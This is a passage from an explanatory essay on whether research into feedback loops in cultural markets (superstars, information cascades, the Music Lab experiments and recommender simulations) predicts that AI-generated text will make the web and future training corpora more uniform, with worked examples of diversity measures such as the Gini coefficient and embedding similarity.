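# Do feedback loops in cultural markets predict whether AI-generated text will make the web more uniform for future models?

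## The forecast, and the kinds of diversity it could be about

Cultural markets sell songs, films, books and similar goods whose quality is hard to judge before trying them. Buyers therefore look to what other people chose, and shops and streaming services help them do so with charts and recommendations. This creates a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes part of its next input, because the choices of earlier buyers become part of what later buyers see. Researchers have studied this loop for decades, largely because cultural markets tend to produce a few very large hits and many titles that almost nobody buys.

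There is now a similar worry about text on the web. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous quantities of existing text. People publish some of what LLMs write, and developers train later LLMs on text that includes it. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) treated the two loops as cases of one process, in which human choices supply the data for an algorithm and the algorithm then shapes the next choices. They cited experiments in which LLMs lost "linguistic diversity in the form and substance of the generated text" after further training on LLM output, and they expected the effect to spread as machines came to write more of the web. They also listed a more standard language as a possible benefit.

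Much of the public shares the expectation. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults about AI text (text that an LLM wrote or substantially edited). About 61% leaned towards agreeing that the range of ideas and viewpoints online shrinks as AI text spreads, and 83% leaned towards agreeing that a uniform voice is replacing individual writing styles. A person can hold either belief without the other, and neither is about how sales divide among titles, which is what researchers on cultural markets usually measure.

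### The two loops

In a music service's feedback loop, a listener plays a song and the service records the play. The service uses all its listeners' records to compute charts and train a recommender, which is software that suggests items based on what people chose before. The next listener sees the charts and suggestions and plays something, perhaps one of the songs shown. The service records that play too, and later retrains the recommender on the longer record. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) explains that common recommenders work from sales or ratings, so they cannot suggest a product with hardly any sales history, however well it would suit the customer. Recommenders suggest popular products more often, customers buy those products more often, and the updated record favours them further.

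Fleder and Hosanagar deliberately kept the catalogue of songs unchanged. They distinguished product diversity, the range of products a firm offers, from sales diversity, the way sales divide among those products, and studied only sales diversity.

On the web, the texts change because of how an LLM learns. An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model's probabilities approximate how often each continuation occurs in the training text. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved that the match is exact in the ideal case, where the model is flexible enough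 to represent the text collection's next-token probabilities and training minimises the standard error measure (cross-entropy). The model writes by picking one token after another according to its probabilities, so an expression that is rare in the training text is usually rare in the output. Later stages of training shift the probabilities again, for instance towards answers that people rate highly.

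This kind of learning needs a great deal of text, most of which is on the web. An article in Communications of the ACM lists book databases, Wikipedia and Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages) among the sources. Developers combine text from such sources into a training corpus, the text a model first learns from. People then use the finished model to generate text and publish some of it, often after editing. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it reaches, collects the new pages along with the old. The developers of a later model filter the copies, remove duplicates and train on what remains.

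People make choices at several points in this loop. The machine-learning researcher Yarin Gal told Communications of the ACM that chatbot users filter out false or nonsensical output before posting. Half of Riis's theory rests on such filters, and in that theory the long-run result depends on what they favour. Researchers call the damage the loop can do to later models "model collapse", though they do not agree on a definition.

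The market loop feeds back a record of choices among songs that do not change, while the web loop feeds back the texts themselves. A finding about how unequal sales become therefore does not automatically apply to how similar texts become.

### Balance, likeness and rarity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how ecologists, economists and scholars in many other fields use the word "diversity" and found the same three properties under different names. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the whole is divided among them, and disparity is how much they differ from one another. Each is necessary for diversity, but none is sufficient. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than somewhat fewer species of insects, reptiles and mammals, although the beetles have more variety. An electricity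 supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources. Stirling doubted that there was a single right way to combine the properties into an index, because how much weight to give each is a matter of judgement.

Roughly the same split applies to the web. Attention can gather on fewer pages (a loss of balance), pages can become more alike (a loss of disparity), or rare words and ideas can vanish (a loss of variety). In ordinary speech "homogenise" covers all three, but each has its own measure.

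Concentration is how unequally attention or sales are spread over the items on offer, and its usual measure is the Gini coefficient. Line up the items from the least to the most popular, and let L(u) be the share of all sales that goes to the least popular fraction u of them. If all items sell equally, the bottom half of the list has half the sales, and L(u) = u everywhere. Fleder and Hosanagar define the coefficient as

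G = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ L(u) du

so that it is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items take nearly everything. For a list of n items with sales x₁ to xₙ and average sales x̄, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, use the equivalent form

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

which is the average gap between two items divided by twice the average sales. For a sense of scale, Fleder and Hosanagar collected earlier estimates of 0.70 for an online clothing retailer, 0.724 for debut music albums and about 0.75 for online bookselling.

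Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, argues that the Gini coefficient measures only balance. The coefficient is 0 for two pages with equal readership, and also for two million. The formula also ignores the content of the items. If every song on a service became a cover of the same tune but the sales of each song stayed the same, the coefficient would not change.

Content similarity is how alike the items themselves are, regardless of how much attention each one gets. For text, researchers often measure it with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. The numbers define an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Developers train the network so that texts with related meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their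 arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaging the similarity over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs in a collection of n texts gives one number for the whole collection.

Dolezal and colleagues computed this average for monthly samples of archived web pages, using 384-dimensional embeddings. It was 0.0701 among pages that a detector classified as AI text and 0.0526 among the rest. The first figure is a third higher, but both are close to zero because two random web pages seldom share a subject.

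A similarity score therefore means little without a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to a prominent claim that LLMs give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended questions. The original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two answers to one prompt share a subject and a task, whoever writes them, and Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the measured uniformity to this overlap. Average similarity in web samples can also rise because topics shift, for example when more pages about cryptocurrency appear in a given month, even if nobody has begun to write more like anybody else.

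Content similarity can also be measured in cultural markets. *Does digitization lead to the homogenization of cultural content?* is a study of weekly music charts in ten countries from 1990 to 2015. The acoustic diversity of the songs fell during the periods the researchers associate with iTunes and YouTube, then rose significantly once streaming services such as Spotify arrived. Charts contain only hits, so such changes can come from listeners choosing different songs as well as from musicians making different ones. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to assume that digital distribution pushes content in one direction.

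The tail is the many items, words or ideas that each occur rarely. A researcher can measure it by setting a threshold, such as one occurrence per million words, and then either counting the different words below it or adding up their share of the text. Riis gives the arithmetic that shows why rare forms are vulnerable. If a word makes up a fraction p of a model's output, and people publish a batch of M words, the chance that the word is missing from the batch is (1 − p)ᴹ. In a batch of a million words, that chance is about 37% for a word with a frequency of one in a million, and about 1 in 22,000 for a word ten times as common. A simple model that learns only from this batch, and gives no probability to words absent from it, can never produce the missing word.

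In the same calculation, the number of different rare words falls from one round to the next, but their expected combined share stays the same, because on average the surviving words gain what the missing ones lose. A researcher using either measure must compare samples of equal size, since a larger collection contains more different words in any case. Researchers must also judge which rare items matter, because rare strings include misspellings, whose loss would matter to few people. To count rare ideas, they must first decide when two sentences express the same idea.

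### Ten invented pages

Suppose ten people each keep a web page about baking bread, and the pages together get 100 visits a day. One page gets 55 visits and the other nine get 5 each. The popular page differs from each of the others by 50 visits. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so the gaps add up to 2 × 9 × 50 = 900. The denominator is 2 × 10² × 10 = 2,000, so G = 0.45. Each baker has their own writing style, and every pair of pages has an embedding similarity of 0.20. Each page also has one tip that appears on none of the others.

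Now six of the bakers have the same chatbot rewrite their pages, and a search engine starts sending visitors evenly to all ten pages. Each page gets 10 visits, so G falls to 0. The six rewritten pages form 15 pairs with a similarity of 0.80, while the other 30 pairs stay at 0.20. The average similarity is now (15 × 0.80 + 30 × 0.20) / 45 = 0.40.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of visits | 0.45 | 0 |
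| Average pairwise similarity | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Tips found on only one page | 10 | between 4 and 10 |

Diversity rises if measured only by the Gini coefficient and falls if measured only by similarity, and both calculations are correct. Neither measures how many tips remain. There are still ten if the chatbot kept the six bakers' unusual tips, but only four if it dropped them.

The change also affects readers and crawlers differently. Suppose we pick two visits at random and count a page's similarity to itself as 1. Before the change, both visits fall on the same page with probability 0.325, mostly because of the one popular page, so the expected similarity of what the two visitors read is 0.325 + 0.675 × 0.20 = 0.46. After the change, it is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46. Visitors' reading is as varied as before because the more even spread of visits exactly offsets the greater similarity between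 pages. But if a crawler saves each page once, regardless of how often it is visited, the average similarity between different pages in its collection doubles from 0.20 to 0.40.

### One person's variety and everyone's

Individual diversity is the variety that one person consumes, and aggregate diversity is the variety that everyone together consumes. One can rise while the other falls. In one set of simulations by Fleder and Hosanagar, a recommender that gave less weight to bestsellers raised the average number of different products per customer from 1.67 to 1.83. The Gini coefficient of total sales also rose, from 0.72 to 0.74, which means sales became more concentrated, because many customers were finding the same products that were new to them.

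Another quantity is how much people resemble one another. Barlacchi and colleagues measure it by overlap, the number of items that two users have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. This similarity does not determine concentration. Fleder and Hosanagar observe that customers are identical both when they all buy a single product, which gives a Gini coefficient near 1, and when they all buy every product equally, which gives a coefficient of 0.

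Barlacchi and colleagues also compute a Gini coefficient for each user over the items that user has consumed. The limits that Leydesdorff described affect this measure in practice. A listener who plays only two artists, equally often, gets a coefficient of 0, the best possible value, while a listener who has tried fifty artists and has favourites among them does worse. In simulations on data from the music site Last.fm, one recommender lowered the average individual coefficient. The researchers traced this apparent gain in diversity to listeners dividing their plays more evenly among artists they already knew.

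A related split appears among writers. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories and let some of them request story ideas from the LLM GPT-4. Readers rated the stories of writers who could request up to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty than those of unaided writers. Those stories were also 0.72 points more similar to one another on an embedding scale from 0 to 100. For writers who could request only one idea, the increase was 0.87 points. These shifts are small on the full scale, but the unaided writers' scores spanned only 8.1 points. The parallel with recommenders is loose because the individual gain was in the rated quality of one story. The experiment also had a single round, and no later model learned from the stories.

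A training corpus pools the text of everyone who publishes, so the forecast about future models is about aggregate diversity. Finding that an individual writer or reader has more variety than before is not evidence against it.

### Meaning and style

Two texts can say the same thing in different styles. Dolezal and colleagues tested similarity of meaning and of style separately, on samples from 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025. In months with more AI text, the average embedding similarity of the pages was higher (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004). For style, they compared pairs of pages by measuring the overlap between the sets of three-character sequences at the beginning of each page. (Their results section mentions "style embeddings", but the methods section describes this overlap.) The correlation between this overlap and the amount of AI text was 0.24 (p = 0.17). With 33 data points,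 that is compatible with either no change in style or a moderate one. Three-character sequences are also a crude measure of style, because they reflect a page's subject too.

The split is clearer in comparisons between LLMs. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that "models say similar things in different words". They gave 18 models the same open-ended prompts and compared the answers on 25 measures, each scaled so that 1 means two different models' answers are as similar as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are as different as random pairs. Embedding similarity was 0.905, overlap in word sequences was 0.341, and similarity in how answers end was 0.101.

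The same researchers had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and form, and the ratings show the limits of embeddings. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning, against 0.606 for a method that matches texts sentence by sentence. It had no significant correlation with the ratings for form. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but raters gave it three out of five for meaning and one out of five for form. The choice of method can also reverse a trend. Between the model releases of 2024 and those of 2026, the distance between different models' answers fell by 10.0% when measured with whole-text embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured with sentence matching. Qiu and colleagues studied chatbot answers, which are more alike in subject than web pages are. But a rise in embedding similarity on the web could likewise mean that pages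 share a subject and a gist while their details and wording differ.

### The forecast as three claims

A test of the forecast has to separate a feedback loop from simple mixing. If AI text is less varied than human text, publishing a lot of it makes the web more uniform even if no model ever learns from the result. A feedback loop should produce further change with each generation of models that learns from the previous generation's output. That change must also remain after developers filter the text, since future models learn only from the resulting training corpus. Under these conditions, the forecast consists of the following claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false.

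1. Attention concentrates. As AI text becomes a larger part of the web, the Gini coefficient of visits or links across pages rises, and a growing part of what people read and what models learn comes from a small number of sources.
2. Pages become more alike. The average pairwise embedding similarity of randomly chosen pages rises from one model generation to the next, and it does so among pages on the same subject as well. Style needs a separate measurement.
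3. The tail thins out. In samples of equal size, later training corpora contain fewer different rare words, phrases and ideas than earlier ones, or give them a smaller combined share of the text.

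## What herding and superstar research predicts

Economists and sociologists have long studied the first of these claims, that attention concentrates, in cultural markets. They have proposed several explanations for why a few songs, films and books sell so much more than the rest. These explanations differ on whether the most popular titles are better than the rest, and on whether the same titles would win if the market started over.

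### Stars with and without superior talent

The economist Sherwin Rosen began this line of work in 1981 with *The Economics of Superstars*. His explanation, as summarised in *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005), combines differences in talent with cheap copying. When singers could only perform live, even the best could serve only a limited number of people, so less gifted singers found audiences too. Once a recording costs almost nothing to copy, every listener can hear the best singer, and a small advantage in talent can bring a very large advantage in sales.

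A large audience does not guarantee a large income. Adler retells an example from Borghans and Groot in which two listeners would each pay up to $1 to hear singer A and up to $2 to hear singer B. If each singer can serve only one listener, A earns $1 and B earns $2. If copying is free, B can serve both listeners. But if B charged $1.50, each listener would be only $0.50 better off, and A could win them both by charging $0.25, which would leave them $0.75 better off. Competition keeps B's price down to $1, so B has the whole audience and still earns $2. Something else must explain the fortunes of stars, but talent and copying are enough to concentrate the audience, and they imply that the best singer would always win it.

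Adler's own theory, first published in 1985, doesn't require differences in talent. People enjoy an artist more when they know more about the artist's work, and they learn about it by listening, talking with friends and reading. When an artist is popular, it is easier to find friends to talk to and articles to read. Listeners therefore have a reason to choose what others choose, even among equally good artists. In Adler's model, listeners first pick at random, one artist gets slightly ahead by luck, and others switch to that artist because of the lead. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that early accidents determine which of several possible outcomes occurs. The market becomes as concentrated as in Rosen's theory, but a different artist could become the star if the process were repeated.

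Sales figures have not settled whether talent or popularity explains stars' success. Adler reviews a study by William Hamlen, who measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices and found that better voices sold more records. But quality varied much more than sales did, the reverse of what Rosen's theory predicts. Günther Schulze objected that harmonic quality may be the wrong measure of talent in rock or folk music. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox showed that success among artists fits a Yule distribution, a pattern that arises when a record's chance of finding its next buyer grows with its past sales. They took this as support for Adler, but Schulze pointed out that buyers who choose by talent could produce the same pattern.

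Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found a cleaner test of luck in the Queen Elizabeth piano competition, where the organisers assign the order of performance at random. The order affected the results, and pianists who did well had more success afterwards. Luck can therefore help decide who gets ahead, although the study did not measure how much of a typical star's success is due to luck.

### An information cascade, person by person

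People may also copy one another because others might know something they do not. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* that this can lead to an information cascade, in which a person who has seen what earlier people did is best off following them, regardless of their own information. It is a case of herding (choosing something because others chose it, whatever one's own judgement) in which everybody behaves rationally.

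Suppose one of two new albums is better, and each is equally likely to be that one. People buy one album each, in turn. Every buyer has heard a short sample and formed a private impression, which is right two times out of three. Buyers see what everyone before them bought, but not what those people thought. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

- Person 1 has nothing to go on but a private impression and buys accordingly. Say the purchase is A. Everyone can work out that person 1's impression favoured A, so the odds that A is better are now 2 to 1.
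- Person 2 buys A if the second impression also favours A. If it favours B, the two impressions cancel and person 2 tosses a coin. Say person 2 buys A as well. This is weaker evidence than the first purchase, because it may have come from the coin. It had a probability of 5/6 if A is better and 2/3 if B is better, so it multiplies the odds by 5/4, to 2.5 to 1.
- Person 3 may have an impression that favours B, but this only halves the odds, to 1.25 to 1. A is still the better bet, so person 3 buys A regardless.
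- Person 4 knows that person 3 would have bought A in any case and learns nothing from the purchase. The odds are still 2.5 to 1, and person 4 buys A too. Person 1,000 is in the same position.

Two matching purchases at the start are enough to set off a cascade. If the first two buyers choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third buyer is in the same position as the first. The chance that ten buyers pass without a cascade is (2/9)⁵, or about 1 in 1,850. The cascade settles on the worse album with probability 2/7, or 29%, hardly better than the 33% error rate of one person acting alone. If 100 people could pool their private impressions and go with the majority, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues describe a cascade as a complete blockage of learning in a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*.

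The same arithmetic shows why a cascade breaks easily. A thousand sales of A rest on the impressions of two people, one of whom may have tossed a coin. If a critic who is no more reliable than any buyer publicly prefers B, the odds in favour of A fall to 1.25 to 1. For the next buyer whose own impression favours B, they fall to 0.625 to 1, so that buyer chooses B, and private impressions affect sales again. Bikhchandani and colleagues could therefore explain both why people in one place conform and why mass behaviour can change suddenly. A star in Adler's theory is harder to dislodge, because listeners value the popularity itself, which a critic's opinion does not take away.

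### The Music Lab experiment

A real market has only one history, so nobody can rerun it to check whether a hit would succeed again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this problem by building a small market called Music Lab and running it many times in parallel. They took 48 songs by little-known bands from a music website, and two experts who checked the list recognised none of the bands or songs. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website popular with American teenagers.

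Each participant saw a menu of the songs and could click on one to hear it. While it played, the participant rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it. The researchers randomly assigned 20% of participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. They divided the rest equally among eight "worlds". Participants in a world also saw how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero, and no information passed between worlds. Each world had about 700 participants and the independent group about 1,400.

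The researchers did this twice, with 7,149 participants and then 7,192. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant, so the download count shown beside a song's title did not affect its position. In the second, each world listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. The following figures come from a later account of the same data, Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*.

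| | Experiment 1: random order | Experiment 2: most downloaded first |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of downloads, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient of downloads, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Chance that a participant in a world played its most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance for a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |

In both experiments, every world was more unequal than the independent group. Every world in the second experiment was more unequal than every world in the first. On average, inequality in the worlds exceeded that in the independent group by about 0.10 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second.

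The comparison between the two experiments is harder to interpret than the comparison within the first. The sorted menu changed the songs' positions as well as the prominence of the counts, and people tend to click on what is at the top. The participants also differed. In the first experiment 36% were female, compared with 74% in the second, probably because the recruiting messages appeared in different parts of the website. Salganik and colleagues doubted that this had much effect. Random assignment accounts for differences between participants within each experiment, but position could still have affected the results of the second, where the worlds saw a sorted menu and the independent group saw the songs in random order. The clearest evidence that social information raises inequality therefore comes from the first experiment, in which everyone saw the songs in random order and the worlds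 differed from the independent group only in seeing download counts.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's market share (its fraction of all downloads) across worlds. If mᵢⱼ is the share of song i in world j, the unpredictability of the song is

uᵢ = the average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

and the overall figure U is the average of uᵢ over the 48 songs. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. Two groups of people would differ a little by chance even if nobody influenced anybody. To find out how much, the researchers split the independent group into random halves of about 700 people, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. The worlds differed from one another by more than the halves did, with p < 0.01 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second.

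U was also about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, but Salganik and Watts put the p-value of this increase at about 0.06, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence that a stronger social signal makes success more unequal is therefore better than the evidence that it makes success less predictable.

Songs that did well in the independent group rarely did badly in a world, and songs that did badly in the independent group rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. In the second experiment, predicting each song's share in a world from its share in the independent group gave an error only 16% smaller than guessing that all 48 songs would do equally well. Yet the worlds differed more in the size of a success than in which song came first. Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and found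 that one song was the most popular in seven of the second experiment's eight worlds. In the eighth, it lost to a song that was not especially popular in the other worlds.

The supplement to the original paper mentions that a second measure of inequality, the Herfindahl index, gave similar results. This index is the sum of the squared market shares, which is also the probability that two randomly chosen downloads are of the same song. Under social influence, two people in one world were therefore more likely to end up with the same song than two people choosing independently. But the download shares of two worlds differed more than those of two independent groups. A loop of this kind makes each market more concentrated and, if the markets really are separate, makes them less alike.

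Music Lab used the same 48 recordings in every world from start to finish, so any measure of how alike they sounded would have stayed constant. The experiment measures concentration but provides no direct evidence about content similarity. Testing whether charts make music more alike would require bands to write new songs after seeing which ones had succeeded. Salganik and Watts list the fixed catalogue among the experiment's differences from real markets, where new products arrive all the time.

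### Older listeners and false charts

Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted-menu experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants, divided among an independent group and two worlds. Inequality in the worlds was about the same as before, but different songs won. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad that had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, came fifth in one new world and sixth in the other. Using popularity in one of the new worlds to predict popularity in the old ones reduced the error by only 2%. How concentrated a market becomes seems to depend mostly on how it displays popularity, while which songs win seems to depend mostly on the audience and luck.

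Unpredictability was again higher in the worlds than in the independent group, but apparently lower than it had been with the teenagers. The researchers suspected this was because the new participants in the worlds listened to 7.2 songs each, up from 3.5, and so missed fewer good ones. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the original data, is consistent with that explanation. It separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it, and found that social influence affected only which songs people tried. After listening, they decided largely for themselves whether to download.

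In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested the effect of a false popularity chart on 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they inverted the ranking in two worlds, so that the most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on for all 24 pairs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

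Van de Rijt drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same data. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the inversion had favoured the song that independent listeners liked less. In all 20, that song's share of new downloads was smaller than its displayed lead would suggest, so its lead was shrinking. Among the second half of participants after the swap, the best song was already ahead of the worst, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. These results do not contradict the original ones, because a false boost can bring a song many extra downloads even while its advantage is wearing off. The experiment ended too early to show how far the better songs would recover.

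### When early errors last

Van de Rijt's general argument concerns the strength of influence. Suppose an inferior option A leads a better option B, where "better" means that most people would choose B if they decided independently. A can keep its lead only if

P(next person chooses A) ≥ share of earlier people who chose A

If people respond to popularity more weakly than this, each new group shrinks the lead. Suppose 15% of people would choose A on their own, but 95% of an unrepresentative first group chose it. If each later group's share falls halfway between 15% and the displayed share, 55% of the second group choose A. With groups of equal size, the displayed share drops to 75%, so 45% of the third group choose A, and the decline continues.

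In the experiments that van de Rijt reviewed, people usually resisted influence enough for this to happen. One experiment was a laboratory game of the kind that cascade theory describes. Participants drew a coloured ball from one of two urns, saw the earlier guesses and guessed which urn it came from. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants also guessed wrong, compared with 57% when about 64% were wrong. Participants gave more weight to their own draw than the theory predicts, so their guesses continued to give later participants information.

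The Music Lab worlds also moved towards the independent listeners' ranking. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlated the song rankings in each half with those of the independent group. In the first experiment, the correlations rose from 0.57–0.69 to 0.73–0.81. Samples of the same size drawn from the independent group had a correlation of 0.79 in the later half. In the second experiment, the correlation rose in seven worlds and fell in one, from 0.52 to 0.46. Van de Rijt accepts that social influence made market shares more unequal and harder to predict. The dispute is about the order of the songs, which may depend much less on early accidents in the long run.

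In a new experiment with 5,068 people, Van de Rijt let the process run for longer. Participants chose between two options on seven questions, which covered subjects such as music, wallpapers and environmental proposals. The less preferred option started with a false lead of about 93%. The first 100 participants chose it about half the time, later ones chose it less, and the preferred option ended up with a majority on all seven questions. False leads do not always fade, however. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a field experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues gave random website comments one false positive or negative vote. Users offset the negative votes, but comments with a false positive vote attracted more positive votes than the others.

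The result also changed when people could not see every option. In another version of van de Rijt's experiment, each participant saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked A, the program recorded A without asking. Let s be A's current share and c the probability that a participant who sees both options chooses A. The next recorded choice is then A with probability

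s² + 2s(1 − s)c

which is greater than s exactly when c is above one half. Popular options appear more often, so even a slight majority among those who have a choice is enough to make the lead grow. On two of the seven questions, the popularity counts pushed c above one half, to 54% and 55%, although only 40% and 31% of people without such information preferred A. Both questions locked in on the inferior option.

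Van de Rijt concludes that lasting errors come mainly from barriers that keep people from trying less popular options, and only rarely from a wish to follow the crowd. In Music Lab, people could reach any neglected song by scrolling. Nobody can scroll through a catalogue of millions, so a good song there may stay unheard unless a friend, a shop or a recommender suggests it.

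## What recommender research predicts

Recommenders can show people neglected titles they would never have found by scrolling, and in the 2000s many expected this to be the main effect. Chris Anderson's book *The Long Tail* (2006) is named after the many titles that each sell only a few copies. He argued that online shops could afford to stock these titles, and that software would help customers "move from the world they know ('hits') to the world they don't ('niches')". A few researchers suspected the opposite, including Mooney and Roy, who remarked in passing in 2000 that recommenders based on other people's choices might make everyone's choices more alike.

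Early sales data left it unclear whether recommenders make sales more or less concentrated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a clothing retailer's sales were less concentrated on its website than in its printed catalogue, although both offered the same products. But the website had search tools as well as a recommender, and the recommender was not a collaborative filter, the most common type. A collaborative filter bases its suggestions on people with similar histories, or on products that often occur in the same histories. The main alternative, a content-based recommender, compares the products' attributes. A company that tested recommenders for several hundred firms told researchers that only two of those firms used content-based ones.

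### Two urns

Fleder and Hosanagar reduced the market to two products, white and black, to isolate the effect of recommending what already sells. Both stay on sale throughout, so the supply of goods is fixed. Customers arrive one at a time, and each buys one product.

1. The customer draws a ball from the first urn, where a fraction p of the balls are white. The colour is what this customer would buy without any advice.
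2. The shop recommends whichever colour is in the majority in a second urn, which holds a ball for every past purchase plus one white and one black ball to start with. If the colours are tied, the shop tosses a coin.
3. With probability r, the customer accepts the recommendation. Otherwise the customer buys the colour drawn in step 1.
4. The shop adds a ball of the purchased colour to the second urn, and the next customer arrives.

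A white sale can happen in two ways. With probability 1 − r the customer ignores the recommendation, and then buys white with probability p. With probability r the customer accepts it, and then buys white only if the shop recommended white. Let X be the white share of the second urn, and let g(X) be the probability that the shop recommends white, which is 1 if X is above one half, 0 if X is below one half and ½ if there is a tie. Then

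P(next sale is white) = p(1 − r) + r·g(X)

This probability is h = p(1 − r) + r while white leads and a lower value, l = p(1 − r), while black leads. White's share of sales moves towards h as long as white stays ahead, and towards l as long as black does. White's lead can last only if h is above one half, and black's only if l is below one half.

In Fleder and Hosanagar's first example, p = 0.90 and r = 0.25, so customers strongly favour white and usually ignore the shop's recommendation. White's chance of getting each new sale is h = 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.925 when white leads and l = 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 when black leads. Since white gets most new sales even when black leads, black's lead cannot last. White always ends up with a share of about 0.93, slightly more than the 0.90 it would have had without recommendations.

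In the second example, p = 0.55 and r = 0.75, so customers barely favour white and accept most recommendations. Now h = 0.8875 and l = 0.1375, so either colour can keep its lead, and white's final share is either 0.89 or 0.14. The first sale is white with probability 0.51. If white is one sale ahead, black eventually draws level with probability (1 − h)/h, or about 0.13. If black is one sale ahead, white eventually draws level with probability l/(1 − l), or about 0.16. Black therefore wins the market about 48% of the time, even though customers would prefer white without recommendations. The outcome is again path-dependent, and both possible final splits are far more concentrated than the original 55–45.

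A recommender can also make the two shares more equal. With p = 0.60 and r = 0.25, white ends with either 70% or 45%. The 45% outcome, which occurs about 19% of the time, is closer to an even split than the original 60–40. But concentration still rises on average, as it does for nearly all values of p and r.

The model's recommendation rule is extreme, since a product with 51% of past sales gets every recommendation. The model also leaves out the benefit Anderson expected, that recommendations would introduce people to new products, because every customer knows both products from the start.

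### From two products to fifty

Fleder and Hosanagar added discovery in a computer simulation. They placed 50 customers and 50 products on a map of tastes, where customers prefer the products closest to them. At first, customers know many of the mainstream products at the centre of the map and a few near their own position. A recommendation makes a customer permanently aware of a product and more likely to buy it on that occasion.

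| What the shop recommends | Average Gini coefficient of sales |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| The five bestselling products | 0.85 |
| The product most popular with similar customers | 0.81 |
| The same, with less weight on overall bestsellers | 0.74 |
| The product with median sales | 0.61 |
| The product with the lowest sales | 0.45 |

The ordinary collaborative filter, in the third row, reduced both kinds of diversity. Sales became more concentrated, and the average number of different products per customer fell from 1.67 to 1.47. Only the version that gave less weight to bestsellers produced the combination described earlier, in which individuals bought a wider variety of products while total sales became more concentrated. Researchers now call this the diversity paradox, and it depended on the recommender's design even in the simulations that made it well known.

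The results also depended on the temporary boost. When Fleder and Hosanagar removed it, so that recommendations only informed customers, the ordinary filter raised the Gini coefficient by just 1.4%, and the version with less weight on bestsellers lowered it by 1.4%. Anderson's mechanism therefore works in this model, but the boost used for the table is large enough to outweigh it.

The table also shows that a recommender's effect depends on what it replaces. Adding a collaborative filter makes a shop's sales more concentrated if customers previously had no guidance, but less concentrated if the filter replaces a bestseller list.

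### A retailer tests recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested the first of these situations on real shoppers. They used data from a two-week experiment in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's largest retailers, covering 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. The retailer randomly assigned about a tenth of visitors to see products that "people who viewed this item also viewed", and another tenth to see a similar panel based on purchases. The rest saw no recommendations.

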